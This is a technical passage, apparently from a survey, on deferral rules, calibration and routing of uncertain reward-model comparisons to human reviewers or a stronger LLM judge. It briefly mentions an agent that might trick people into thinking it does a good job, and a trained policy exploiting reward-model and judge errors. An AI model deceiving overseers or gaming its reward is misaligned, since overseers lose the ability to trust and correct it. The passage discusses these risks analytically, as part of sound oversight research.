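Asking is cheaper when the first cost exceeds the second, which means:

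p_model − p_reviewer > c / L

If an error costs $20, a review costs $2 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the system should defer to the reviewer whenever the reward model's chance of error is above 20%. If the review cost $8, this threshold would be 50%. Deferring would then rarely save money, because even a random choice between two responses is wrong only half the time.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same rule for passing a case from one classifier to another. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends a version of the rule without a review fee to experts whose reliability changes over time. If the reviewer's error rate in the $2 example rose from 10% to 20% late in a shift, the threshold for asking would rise from 20% to 30%.

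The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Chow's rule gives each rejection a fixed cost, which is equivalent to assuming that the reviewer never errs, so the system defers when p_model > c / L. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c / L = 0.2. The system accepts any prediction with a probability above 80%, so it treats 88% and 96% the same. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, 80% corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, so the system would defer any pair whose scores were closer than that. It would narrowly accept the model's preference between the two answers about the South African president, whose scores were 1.5 apart.

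Many engineers can't quantify the harm of an error. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) shows that they can instead fix the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, or the share of cases that the system must handle without help. Either way, the best strategy ranks cases by expected error and defers those above a cutoff, as Chow's does. A team with time to review 5% of cases should therefore review the 5% with the highest expected error.

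All of this depends on knowing p_model, but a reward model's probabilities are least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An engineer could also set a separate threshold for each language or subject, given enough labeled cases in each.

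Separate thresholds don't help when the classifier's confidence on an input carries no information about how familiar the input is. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) give an example that works like this. A classifier is trained on ten classes, and for some group of pictures it correctly assigns all ten the same probability. Its highest confidence is then 10% on every picture in the group, whether the chance that the picture belongs to an eleventh, unknown class is near zero or near one. A confidence threshold would therefore reject all of these pictures or none.

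Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule that covers both ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs. It needs these quantities:

- r, the expected cost of the model's error if the input is familiar
- a, the expected cost of acting on an unfamiliar input
- c, the cost of a review
- π, the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar
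- g, how many times more common this input is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones

The two possibilities have relative weights of 1 − π and πg. Acting therefore costs (1 − π)r + πg·a, and a review costs (1 − π)c + πg·c. Dividing both by 1 − π and rearranging gives the condition for deferring:

r + (a − c) × π/(1 − π) × g > c

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of 0.2, and the model is wrong on 35% of unfamiliar inputs (a = 0.35). Take an input with r = 0.1 and g = 10. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the left side is 0.115 and the system should act. If 20% are unfamiliar, the left side is 0.475 and the system should defer, even though the input and the detector are the same.

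The rule also shows why one score is not enough. In a test on synthetic data, Franc, Prusa and Paplham required the system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. A score based only on r could not meet this requirement. The error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 15.7% with a score based only on g and 13.3% with a combination of r and g.

### Reviewer hours at two base rates

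The share of unfamiliar inputs also determines how much of the reviewers' time is useful. The table below assumes 100,000 responses, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs, three minutes per review, and an FPR@95 of 71.46%, which LeVine and colleagues measured for translated responses.

| | 1% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged | 285 | 5,708 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 715 | 14,292 |
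| Familiar inputs flagged | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| Share of flags that are unfamiliar inputs | 5.4% | 58.8% |
| Reviewer hours | 262 | 485 |
| Reviewer minutes per unfamiliar input caught | 55 | 5 |

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, reviewers spend nearly an hour to find each one, because familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate produces thousands of false flags. When unfamiliar inputs are common, most flags are correct, but 14,292 unfamiliar inputs reach the reward model without review. The detector misses 71.46% of unfamiliar inputs in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at the share of correct flags would wrongly conclude that it worked much better in the second.

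Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but quickly increases the reviewers' workload. If familiar and unfamiliar scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the trade-off would be symmetrical, and missing 5% of unfamiliar inputs would mean flagging about 71% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, reviewers would spend about 3,585 hours on 71,695 cases to catch 950 unfamiliar inputs.

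Reviewers would also find only slightly more errors in flagged cases than in randomly chosen ones. At the error rates of LeVine and colleagues' reward model, and if flagged inputs of each kind are no harder than unflagged ones of the same kind, 28.1% of flagged cases in the first column would contain errors, compared with 27.8% of random cases. In the second column, the figures are 31.6% and 29.0%.

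### Controlling the miss rate with reviewers' labels

Reviewers' decisions also provide labeled unfamiliar inputs, which the percentile method lacks. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to adjust the threshold during operation. At first the system flags everything. Later, reviewers label every flagged input and a small random share of the unflagged ones. If that share is 2%, each unfamiliar input found in that sample counts 50 times in the estimate of the miss rate, since it stands for about 50 that reviewers would have found by checking every unflagged input. The system then computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each possible threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the limit, such as 5%, it chooses the one that flags the fewest inputs.

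With high probability, the miss rate stays below the limit at all times, as long as the distributions don't change. But the bound is wide at first, so reviewers must find many unfamiliar inputs before the system can let anything pass unreviewed. With 95% confidence, 100 possible thresholds and a 5% limit, the paper's formula gives about 15,500. Finding that many takes 77,500 reviews if 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, or 3,875 hours at three minutes each, and 1.55 million reviews if 1% are. Far fewer reviews are enough if an engineer doesn't need the guarantee to cover every threshold at all times. With 400 labeled unfamiliar inputs, the standard error of a measured 5% miss rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

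Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) extended the method in *ASAT* by also retraining the detector's score on the unfamiliar inputs that reviewers find. On the OpenOOD benchmarks, this let a larger number of familiar inputs pass at the same limit on misses. But when the unfamiliar inputs change, the miss rate can exceed the limit until reviewers supply enough new labels. In reinforcement learning, the policy's responses change throughout training, so the system might never catch up.

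A reviewer usually can't tell whether a response resembles a reward model's training data, whereas a radiologist can tell that a brain scan shows a condition outside the classifier's categories. But the reviewer can say which of two responses is better. If reviewers record that judgment instead of labeling responses "unfamiliar", the same weighted count estimates the share of the reward model's errors that aren't flagged, which is more useful.

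### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply it to human preferences in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. Suppose a language model ranks five responses to each prompt, and an engineer wants a shortlist that contains the human favorite at least 90% of the time. With 99 labeled prompts, the procedure is:

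1. For each labeled prompt, record the position at which the model ranked the human favorite.
2. Sort the 99 positions from smallest to largest.
3. Take the value in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of labeled prompts and α is the allowed failure rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th value. Suppose it is 3.
4. For each new prompt, keep the model's top three responses.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning the labeled cases and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. If so, the new prompt's value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values, apart from ties, and has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest labeled value. The 90% is an average over prompts, so the shortlist could still fail much more often on one subject. Li, Zhou and colleagues then choose one response from the shortlist if its margin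 is large enough, and otherwise abstain or escalate.

Setting a detector's threshold at a percentile of familiar scores is almost the same as using the conformal rule. With 2,000 familiar scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, the conformal rule uses the 1,901st score instead of the 1,900th. Its guarantee then covers false alarms on new inputs of the familiar kind, but not unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses.

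A threshold can also limit errors among the cases a system decides by itself. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did this for language models that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false". For each possible threshold, they counted the verdicts in the calibration set that the system would accept and the errors among them, then calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper confidence limit on the true error rate. For example, 28 errors in 400 accepted verdicts give an observed rate of 7% and a 95% upper bound of about 9.5%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit. With 32 errors, the observed rate is 8%, but the bound is about 10.6%, so the threshold fails. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to bring the bound below 5%.

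If the judge's uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web and runs the judge again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. If the uncertainty is above that threshold too, the system abstains and marks the case for human review. The experiments did not include human reviewers.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges and two answering models on four sets of 2,000 questions, using half of each set for calibration. The average error rate over 100 random splits was at or below the limit in every combination. The share of verdicts that the system could accept varied enormously. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model:

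| Question set | Accepted at a 10% error limit | Accepted at a 20% limit | Accepted at a 20% limit, without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 100% | 59% |
| PopQA | 87% | 100% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 82% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 74% | 5% |

A system can keep its error rate low by accepting almost no cases and sending the rest to a person. At the 10% error limit on HotpotQA, 96% of cases would go to a person. If each review takes three minutes, reviewers would spend 4,800 hours for every 100,000 cases the system receives.

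The bound holds for any one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but in the main experiments Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs and kept the one that accepted the most verdicts, which favors pairs that happened to look good in the calibration sample. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. At the 20% limit, it lowered acceptance from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They argue that this correction is much too cautious, since neighboring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the uncorrected version controlled errors well in practice. Average error rates only partly support the uncorrected version, because the guarantee concerns how often a single calibration stays under the limit.

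### When the calibration data no longer match

Calibration fails off the training distribution because new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose a system's threshold is calibrated to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below 10%, and the rate on familiar inputs is 7%. If unfamiliar inputs later make up a fifth of the accepted verdicts and 35% of those are wrong, the overall error rate rises to 12.6%, exceeding the limit despite the calibration.

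Badshah and colleagues state that any change of task, judge or answering model requires a new calibration. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the answering model, and every update changes it. They tested a milder change by repeating the web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but error rates stayed below the limits and acceptance changed by at most six percentage points. The questions, answers and judge had not changed, so this is only weak evidence that error rates would stay below the limits with a new policy.

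Several methods weaken the exchangeability condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers cases where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. It weights each calibration case by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new distribution to its frequency in the old one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this approach is practical mainly when the ratio depends only on the input or only on the label.

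Language models fit the condition unusually well. People's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, and an engineer can compute the probability of a response under both the old and the new policy. But the weights quickly become extreme. If the new policy makes each token of a 500-token response 2% more likely on average, the response gets a weight of about 20,000. If the other 999 calibration cases have a weight of 1, that single response has 95% of the total weight. Responses that the old policy almost never wrote, including the exploits that optimization produces, will not appear in the calibration set at all.

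*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a method that doesn't require the ratio. The engineer chooses weights in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases, and a weighted sum of total variation distances bounds the loss of coverage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The method suits a policy that changes slowly and reviewers who keep labeling its latest responses. After an abrupt change, the distances approach 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

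*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by how far the distribution of scores has shifted, using unlabeled data from the new distribution. Unlabeled responses are easy to collect during training, so an engineer could use such a bound to decide when to pay for new labels.

### What to monitor after launch

The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no labels. With the detector in the base-rate table, a rise in unfamiliar inputs from 1% to 5% would raise the flag rate from 5.2% to 6.2%. For a system that handles 10,000 inputs a day, that is 618 flags instead of 523. The normal daily variation is about 22 flags, so the change would be visible within a day. A steady flag rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new kind of input that the detector scores as familiar would leave the rate the same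 or lower it.

Engineers can use reviewers' decisions to measure the detector's precision, which here means the share of flagged cases in which the reviewer overrules the reward model. They should keep comparing precision with the error rate among unflagged cases, as they did when testing the detector before launch.

Reviewers can find out what the detector misses only by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. In the 1% example, 94,765 responses pass without a flag. Reviewing 2% of them, or 1,895 cases, takes about 95 hours. If reviewers find 19 serious errors, the best estimate is 950 serious errors among all the unflagged responses, with a 95% range of roughly 520 to 1,380. If they find none, there could still be as many as 150. When people know in advance which cases matter most, they can sample those at a higher rate and give each one a correspondingly smaller weight in the total.

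Old labels become misleading when inputs change. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested windows that keep only recent labels, so that the threshold recovers sooner after a shift. A short window reacts quickly but contains fewer labels, which widens the bound and leads to more flags. When engineers know the date of a change, such as the release of a new policy or reward model, they can discard the old labels and have reviewers check a larger random sample until the new calibration is ready.

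## Handing a flagged case to a person or a stronger judge

A flag means only that the reward model's score may be unreliable. The system can then halt, wait for a label, let an operator take over, fall back on a safe default, or ask a stronger model. The right choice depends on how long the case can wait and whether the person or model that receives it will judge it better than the reward model would.

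### Options after a flag

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of reward modeling that applies Leike and colleagues' proposal to one narrow domain and also trains the agent to halt when it reaches a state far enough outside the training distribution.

If the agent halts in unfamiliar situations, the reward model only has to be right in situations the agent treats as familiar. The safety of the scheme then depends partly on how hard it is to train a model to distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Hubinger adds that it also depends on whether the agent can trick people into thinking it is doing a good job. Halting also keeps the system narrow, which limits its uses.

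An agent that learns to halt may fail to halt in states unlike any it trained on. Engineers can reduce this risk with a separate program that stops the agent whenever the detector's score passes a threshold, although the program will still miss whatever the detector misses. Stopping also has to be safe. A chatbot can stop at any point, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil could do more harm by freezing than by finishing its task.

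For a system like the robot, engineers can write a safe default in advance, such as putting the pan down on the nearest clear surface. A language model's default might be the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. The default has to be acceptable regardless of the reward model's judgment, because the flag has put that judgment in doubt.

A flagged comparison can wait for a label when nothing depends on an immediate answer. It joins a queue while training continues on the other comparisons, and the label can later be added to the training data. Taking over an agent's task demands much more of the operator than choosing the better of two responses, because the operator has to find out what the agent has already done and what it was about to do, perhaps in a few seconds.

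### Time in training and at run time

In reinforcement learning, each policy update waits for the rewards on a batch of responses. Xu and colleagues report a run that sent uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. Each batch had 256 prompts with four responses each, which makes six pairs per prompt and 1,536 comparisons in total. Between 92 and 276 of these went to the judge. The judge's hosting service accepted 200 requests a minute, so the limit added at most about a minute and a half per batch.

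People would take far longer. At three minutes per review, 276 comparisons would take 13.8 hours of work, and twenty reviewers working at once would delay each batch by 41 minutes. Over the run's 76 batches, the reviewers would judge about 21,400 comparisons in 1,070 hours of work. A large company could afford that, but training would be paused for more than two days in total.

Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the uncertainty threshold during training to keep the number of requests within the judge's limit. But a batch full of unfamiliar responses would push the threshold up, so more doubtful comparisons would go unreviewed just when the reward model was least reliable. Engineers who use a moving threshold should record it and treat a sharp rise as a warning.

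At run time, how long a flagged case can wait depends on the action. Someone waiting for a chat reply may accept a delay of several seconds, which is enough for a call to a stronger model but not for a person's review. A large payment can usually wait an hour. An agent that scores its plans before acting can raise a flag during planning, which gives the operator more time than a flag raised mid-task.

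### Learning where the person does better

An unfamiliarity score doesn't measure how well the operator will do on a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. A system that considers only the model's confidence will pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing non-pigmented melanoma, the system should leave them to the model, despite its uncertainty.

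Their solution, learning to defer, changes what the system pays for passing on a case. Let s be 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it decides by itself. Ordinary rejection charges a fixed cost c, whereas learning to defer also charges the loss from the operator's own decision:

rejection: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × c

learning to defer: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (operator's loss + c)

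Training minimizes the total over all cases, so the system learns to hand over the cases where the operator does better. Madras and colleagues proved that when the operator's loss is the same on every case, the two objectives are equivalent for a suitable choice of c in each.

They tested the idea on criminal defendants' records, predicting who would reoffend. A second neural network, which had extra information about some defendants, stood in for the human operator. In one test they reversed 30% of this operator's predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to send the operator fewer of the younger defendants' cases and more of the others. The best combinations were more accurate than the model or the operator alone, so an operator who is less accurate on average can still be worth asking about the right cases.

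Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all errors cost the same and reviews are free. The system should defer whenever the operator's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. This is the cost rule for deferral with the review fee set to zero. They also found a way to learn it with a single network, by adding one more output, "defer", to the network's usual answers and training with this loss:

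loss = −log p(correct answer) − [operator was right] × log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the operator was right and 0 otherwise. A reward model would have three outputs: "A is better", "B is better" and "defer". With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the chances that A is better, that B is better and that the operator is right. Suppose A is better in 70% of comparisons of some kind, and the operator is right in 90% of them. The three outputs are then 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the system defers. If the operator were right in only 60%, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would choose A.

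Training one network both to classify and to decide when to defer lets it focus on cases the expert gets wrong, which helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, this method reached 70.1% accuracy. A method that modeled the classifier's and the expert's reliability separately, then followed whichever was more confident, reached 62.3%.

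Mozannar and Sontag also used real human labels from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's answers for each of 10,000 small photographs. They simulated an average annotator by drawing from these answers. This annotator was right on 95.2% of photographs overall, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The classifier labeled 52% of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest to the annotator. Together they were right on 96.3%. Compared with a person labeling everything, this roughly halved the human work and removed about a fifth of the errors.

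This kind of training needs both the correct answer and the operator's answer for the same case. That is harder to arrange for reward models than for image classifiers, because the correct answer to a preference comparison is itself a human judgment. An engineer could have a panel judge several hundred comparisons, take the majority as correct, and measure each operator against it. If that gives too few examples, the engineer can train a model on the small set to predict when the operator errs, then use its predictions to fill in the rest, as Mozannar and Sontag did with CIFAR-10H. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites newer methods for handling missing expert labels, working with several experts, and controlling how much work each one gets.

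Combining a model with a human reviewer can also create faults that neither has alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested the detection of offensive tweets and measured the gap in false-positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but it rose to 0.449 when the more confident of the two decided each case. Engineers therefore need to measure the whole system's errors for each group of users, even after checking the reward model and the reviewers separately.

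### Mild and severe shifts

A system that learns when to defer can fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as the reward model can, because both learned from the same kind of data. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, address this by placing an out-of-distribution detector in front of the router, the component that decides who handles each case. The detector sends the inputs it flags straight to a person, and the router allocates the rest.

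The detector's threshold is set after deployment, using a small set of new cases. An algorithm can still beat people on inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar, so a threshold that looked sensible before launch may defer too much. Tuning picks the threshold with the highest total reward after subtracting the cost of people's time.

In one simulation, Gao and colleagues moved the average of one input feature by between 1 and 9 standard deviations. The table gives the total reward:

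| Size of shift | People alone | Algorithm alone | Router | Router with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 3 | 1,821 | 3,489 | 3,741 | 3,774 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 7 | 1,821 | 2,561 | 2,651 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

The detector made no clear difference for the smallest shift and raised the reward by 12% for the largest. People alone earned less than the algorithm in every comparison, so sending them every case would have lowered the reward. The benefit came from sending them only the cases where the algorithm was doing badly.

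The results were more extreme when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers photographed from the street. With a small penalty for using people's time, the algorithm's reward was 6,083, the router's was 19,912 and that of simulated people was 43,066. The tuned detector matched the people's reward by sending them every image. That is a good outcome, but it amounts to switching the algorithm off, which an engineer could also have done after looking at the new data. When they trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the detector added almost nothing.

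These experiments favor deferral because the shifts did not affect the annotators. The simulated annotators were assumed to be equally accurate on both kinds of digit. Another test used real annotators' answers about biomedical text, but the researchers created the shift by splitting a single collection, so the "unfamiliar" passages may have been no harder for the annotators. The results apply best to cases that are unfamiliar to the model but not to people.

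### The operator's own errors

That condition holds for some unfamiliar inputs. A reward model trained on English comparisons may misjudge a Spanish response that a Spanish speaker can judge easily. Gao and colleagues cite research in which four-year-old children recognized unusual images better than the leading networks of the time. But a long proof in an obscure field may be as hard for the operator as for the reward model. An exploit might also be a well-written falsehood that both rate highly.

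A reviewer's advantage over a reward model often comes from extra information. The reviewer can open a cited article or run code, while a typical reward model only reads the text. Reviewers lose much of this advantage if their tool shows them two responses and requires a quick choice. In three minutes, a reviewer may be able to compare two summaries but not check five citations.

Operators also differ in accuracy. In the biomedical text data, the five annotators had accuracies of 64%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 93%. A system that assumed they all had the average accuracy of 84% would overestimate the weakest by 20 points. When Gao and colleagues let the router choose among individual annotators, it sent no cases to the weakest one, and total reward rose from 250 to 270 when reviews were free.

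People do worst on the cases they disagree about most. Gao and colleagues compared people's average reward with how predictable their choices were, using a set of posts that annotators had checked for hate speech. Out of a maximum reward of 0.5, people averaged 0.478 where their choices were almost certain, 0.317 where the likelier choice had a probability of 80% to 90%, and only 0.038 where the choice was close to even. Some of the lost reward reflects disagreement rather than error, since the reference labels were also disputed. A detector that responds to aleatoric uncertainty will send the operator many such cases.

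Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Its effect on a review system is easy to calculate. If a reviewer accepts a share a of the reward model's preferences unread and judges the others independently, then:

reviewer's actual error rate = a × p_model + (1 − a) × p_alone

Suppose the reward model is wrong on 40% of flagged cases and a careful reviewer on 10%.

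| Preferences accepted unread | Reviewer's error rate | Improvement on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30 points |
| Half | 25% | 15 points |
| 80% | 34% | 6 points |

If an error costs $20 and a review costs $2, as before, a review has to lower the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points to save money, so a reviewer who accepts 80% of the preferences without reading them would cost more than they save.

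Approval rates are little help in telling whether a user is reading the requests. Suppose an AI agent asks its user for permission before running certain commands, and 1 request in 200 would cause harm. A user who reads every request and never errs approves 99.5% of them, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A high approval rate may mean that the agent asks for sensible things, that it asks too often, or that the user has stopped reading.

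Test cases with known answers are more informative. The people who labeled CIFAR-10H had an attention check every 20 trials, and Gao and colleagues excluded workers who failed more than half of the checks. Engineers can test reward-model reviewers with comparisons where the displayed preference is plainly wrong. A reviewer who accepts half of all preferences unread will fail about half of these tests. Engineers can also reduce the bias by hiding the reward model's preference until the reviewer has chosen.

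Fatigue changes a reviewer's accuracy during the day, so an error rate measured in a short trial may be too low for a full shift. Spreading test cases across the shift would show when accuracy starts to fall. Reviewers may also become less careful if they keep agreeing with the reward model, and in the earlier example with 1% unfamiliar inputs, about 72 of every 100 flagged cases needed no correction. A system that always picks the best reviewer can overload that person. Gao and colleagues suggest raising the penalty that the router assigns to that reviewer, which shifts cases to others, starting with the cases where reassignment does the least harm.

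### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger model

A strong language model can judge flagged cases in place of the operator. Xu and colleagues kept their SNGP reward model's preference on a pair when its uncertainty was below a threshold, and used DeepSeek-R1's verdict when the uncertainty was above it. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random.

RM-Bench, one of their two benchmarks, contains 11,943 comparisons designed so that a response's style can mislead a reward model. These are the average accuracies:

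| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Random routing also gained 9.1 points in the 44.1% row, so most of the improvement there comes from having a better judge. Choosing by uncertainty added another 4.8. The averages imply that the judge was more than 30 points better than the reward model on the pairs the detector selected, and about 11 points better on the others. So the detector found the pairs where the judge helped most, but leaving the others to the reward model saved money and lowered accuracy.

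Accuracy rose most in mathematics, from 59.5% to 83.5%, and in code, from 54.2% to 78.3%. In chat, it rose only from 67.1% to 73.2%, partly because the judge itself was only 76.8% accurate there.

Comparing methods by number of requests slightly overstates the advantage of uncertainty-based routing, because the judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. When 44.1% of pairs went to the judge, the whole evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. By linear interpolation, random routing could have sent more pairs in 3,007 seconds and reached about 78.5% accuracy, which reduces the advantage of choosing by uncertainty to about 3.4 points for equal time. On RewardBench, the other benchmark, uncertainty-based routing was much more efficient than random routing. It reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds by sending 9.2% of pairs, while random routing needed 42.5%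 of pairs and 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

In RewardBench's chat category, the combination beat both models. The reward model alone scored 95.8% and the judge alone 95.5%, but sending 42.5% of all the benchmark's pairs to the judge based on uncertainty gave 98.3% on chat. This can happen when the two models make different mistakes. For example, the reward model might get four of 100 pairs wrong and the judge four others. If the detector sends the judge all four pairs the reward model gets wrong and none that the judge gets wrong, the system makes no errors.

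In the safety category, by contrast, uncertainty routing did worse than random routing at the same rate of requests, reaching 90.0% against 91.6%. The detector was evidently not selecting the safety pairs that the reward model got wrong. An average over the whole benchmark would hide this, and an operator would do better to send a random sample of safety cases than to rely on the detector.

### Effects on the trained policy

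Xu and colleagues then used the same router while training a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their algorithm scores each response by its average reward difference from the other three responses to the prompt. For example, the reward model might score a response 0.5 and 1.0 above two of the others and 1.5 below the third, for an average of zero, and training would leave that response alone. If the router sends the last comparison to the judge and the judge prefers the response, that difference becomes +2 and the average rises to 1.17, so training makes the response more likely.

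The judge's better accuracy produced only modest gains in the policy:

| Training signal | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 18.3% of pairs sent by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 17.5% of pairs sent at random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

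The improvement of 1.7 points over the reward model alone on Arena-Hard could be chance, because the 95% intervals extend about two points in each direction. The evidence for choosing by uncertainty is a little stronger. It beat random routing on Arena-Hard by 1.2 to 2.4 points at all three thresholds tested, but on MT-Bench one of the random runs with fewer requests matched the best score. The run covered about 19,500 prompts once. A longer run would give the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, but whether routing would then help more is untested.

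### What a model gains and risks as the judge

Deferring to a model instead of a person is fast enough to use during training. Fatigue doesn't affect the model, and researchers can measure its accuracy on thousands of cases in an afternoon. On mathematics and code, DeepSeek-R1 would probably judge more accurately than many human reviewers who had three minutes per comparison.

But the judge is also a learned stand-in for human judgment, and some inputs are unfamiliar to it too. The router turned every clear verdict into a reward difference of 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference. That is too high for RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the judge was 76.8% accurate, and too low for mathematics, where it was 95.7% accurate. Engineers could correct this by using labeled cases to set a separate reward difference for each subject.

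Once the judge's verdicts affect the reward, training favors responses that the judge overrates, just as it favored responses that the reward model overrated. The policy must then score well with the reward model on familiar-looking pairs and with the judge on the rest. This is harder than exploiting a single network, but the two may share errors if they learned from similar text. A benchmark of ordinary responses will not reveal these errors, so people need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts on the policy's latest responses, including verdicts that nobody has flagged.

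Xu and colleagues propose estimating the judge's uncertainty too, so that a system could pass cases up through several levels. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. This would involve people where they matter most, if the system can detect when the judge is likely to be wrong.

Asking the judge for its confidence does not work well. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this with 500 simulated three-sided dice. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, predicted how often each side would come up, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

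| Information about the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge's confidence was highest when it had no information about the answer and much lower when its answers were almost perfect. It may have interpreted the question as asking how even the die was, but an operator who used its confidence to choose cases would have done no better than by choosing at random.

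### Choosing cases for expert labels

Lail estimates the judge's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, using labels that experts have already given. The method counts the judge's prediction as λ labels and adds the real labels to them. A regression on past cases sets λ, so a prediction counts for more where the judge has been reliable. The method then splits the estimated uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

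Suppose the judge predicts that experts would split evenly on each of two comparisons, and each prediction counts as five labels. Nobody has labeled the first comparison, while ten experts have labeled the second and split five to five.

| | Estimated share preferring A | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert labels | 50% | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Ten labels, split evenly | 50% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

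A rule based on total uncertainty can't distinguish these cases. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is about three times as large for the unlabeled comparison, where an expert's opinion would be more useful. On the dice, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die.

The test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of its 3,113 items started with 0 to 10 labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items for another label. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by choosing by total uncertainty. Random choice removed 8.3, and choosing by the judge's stated confidence removed 8.1.

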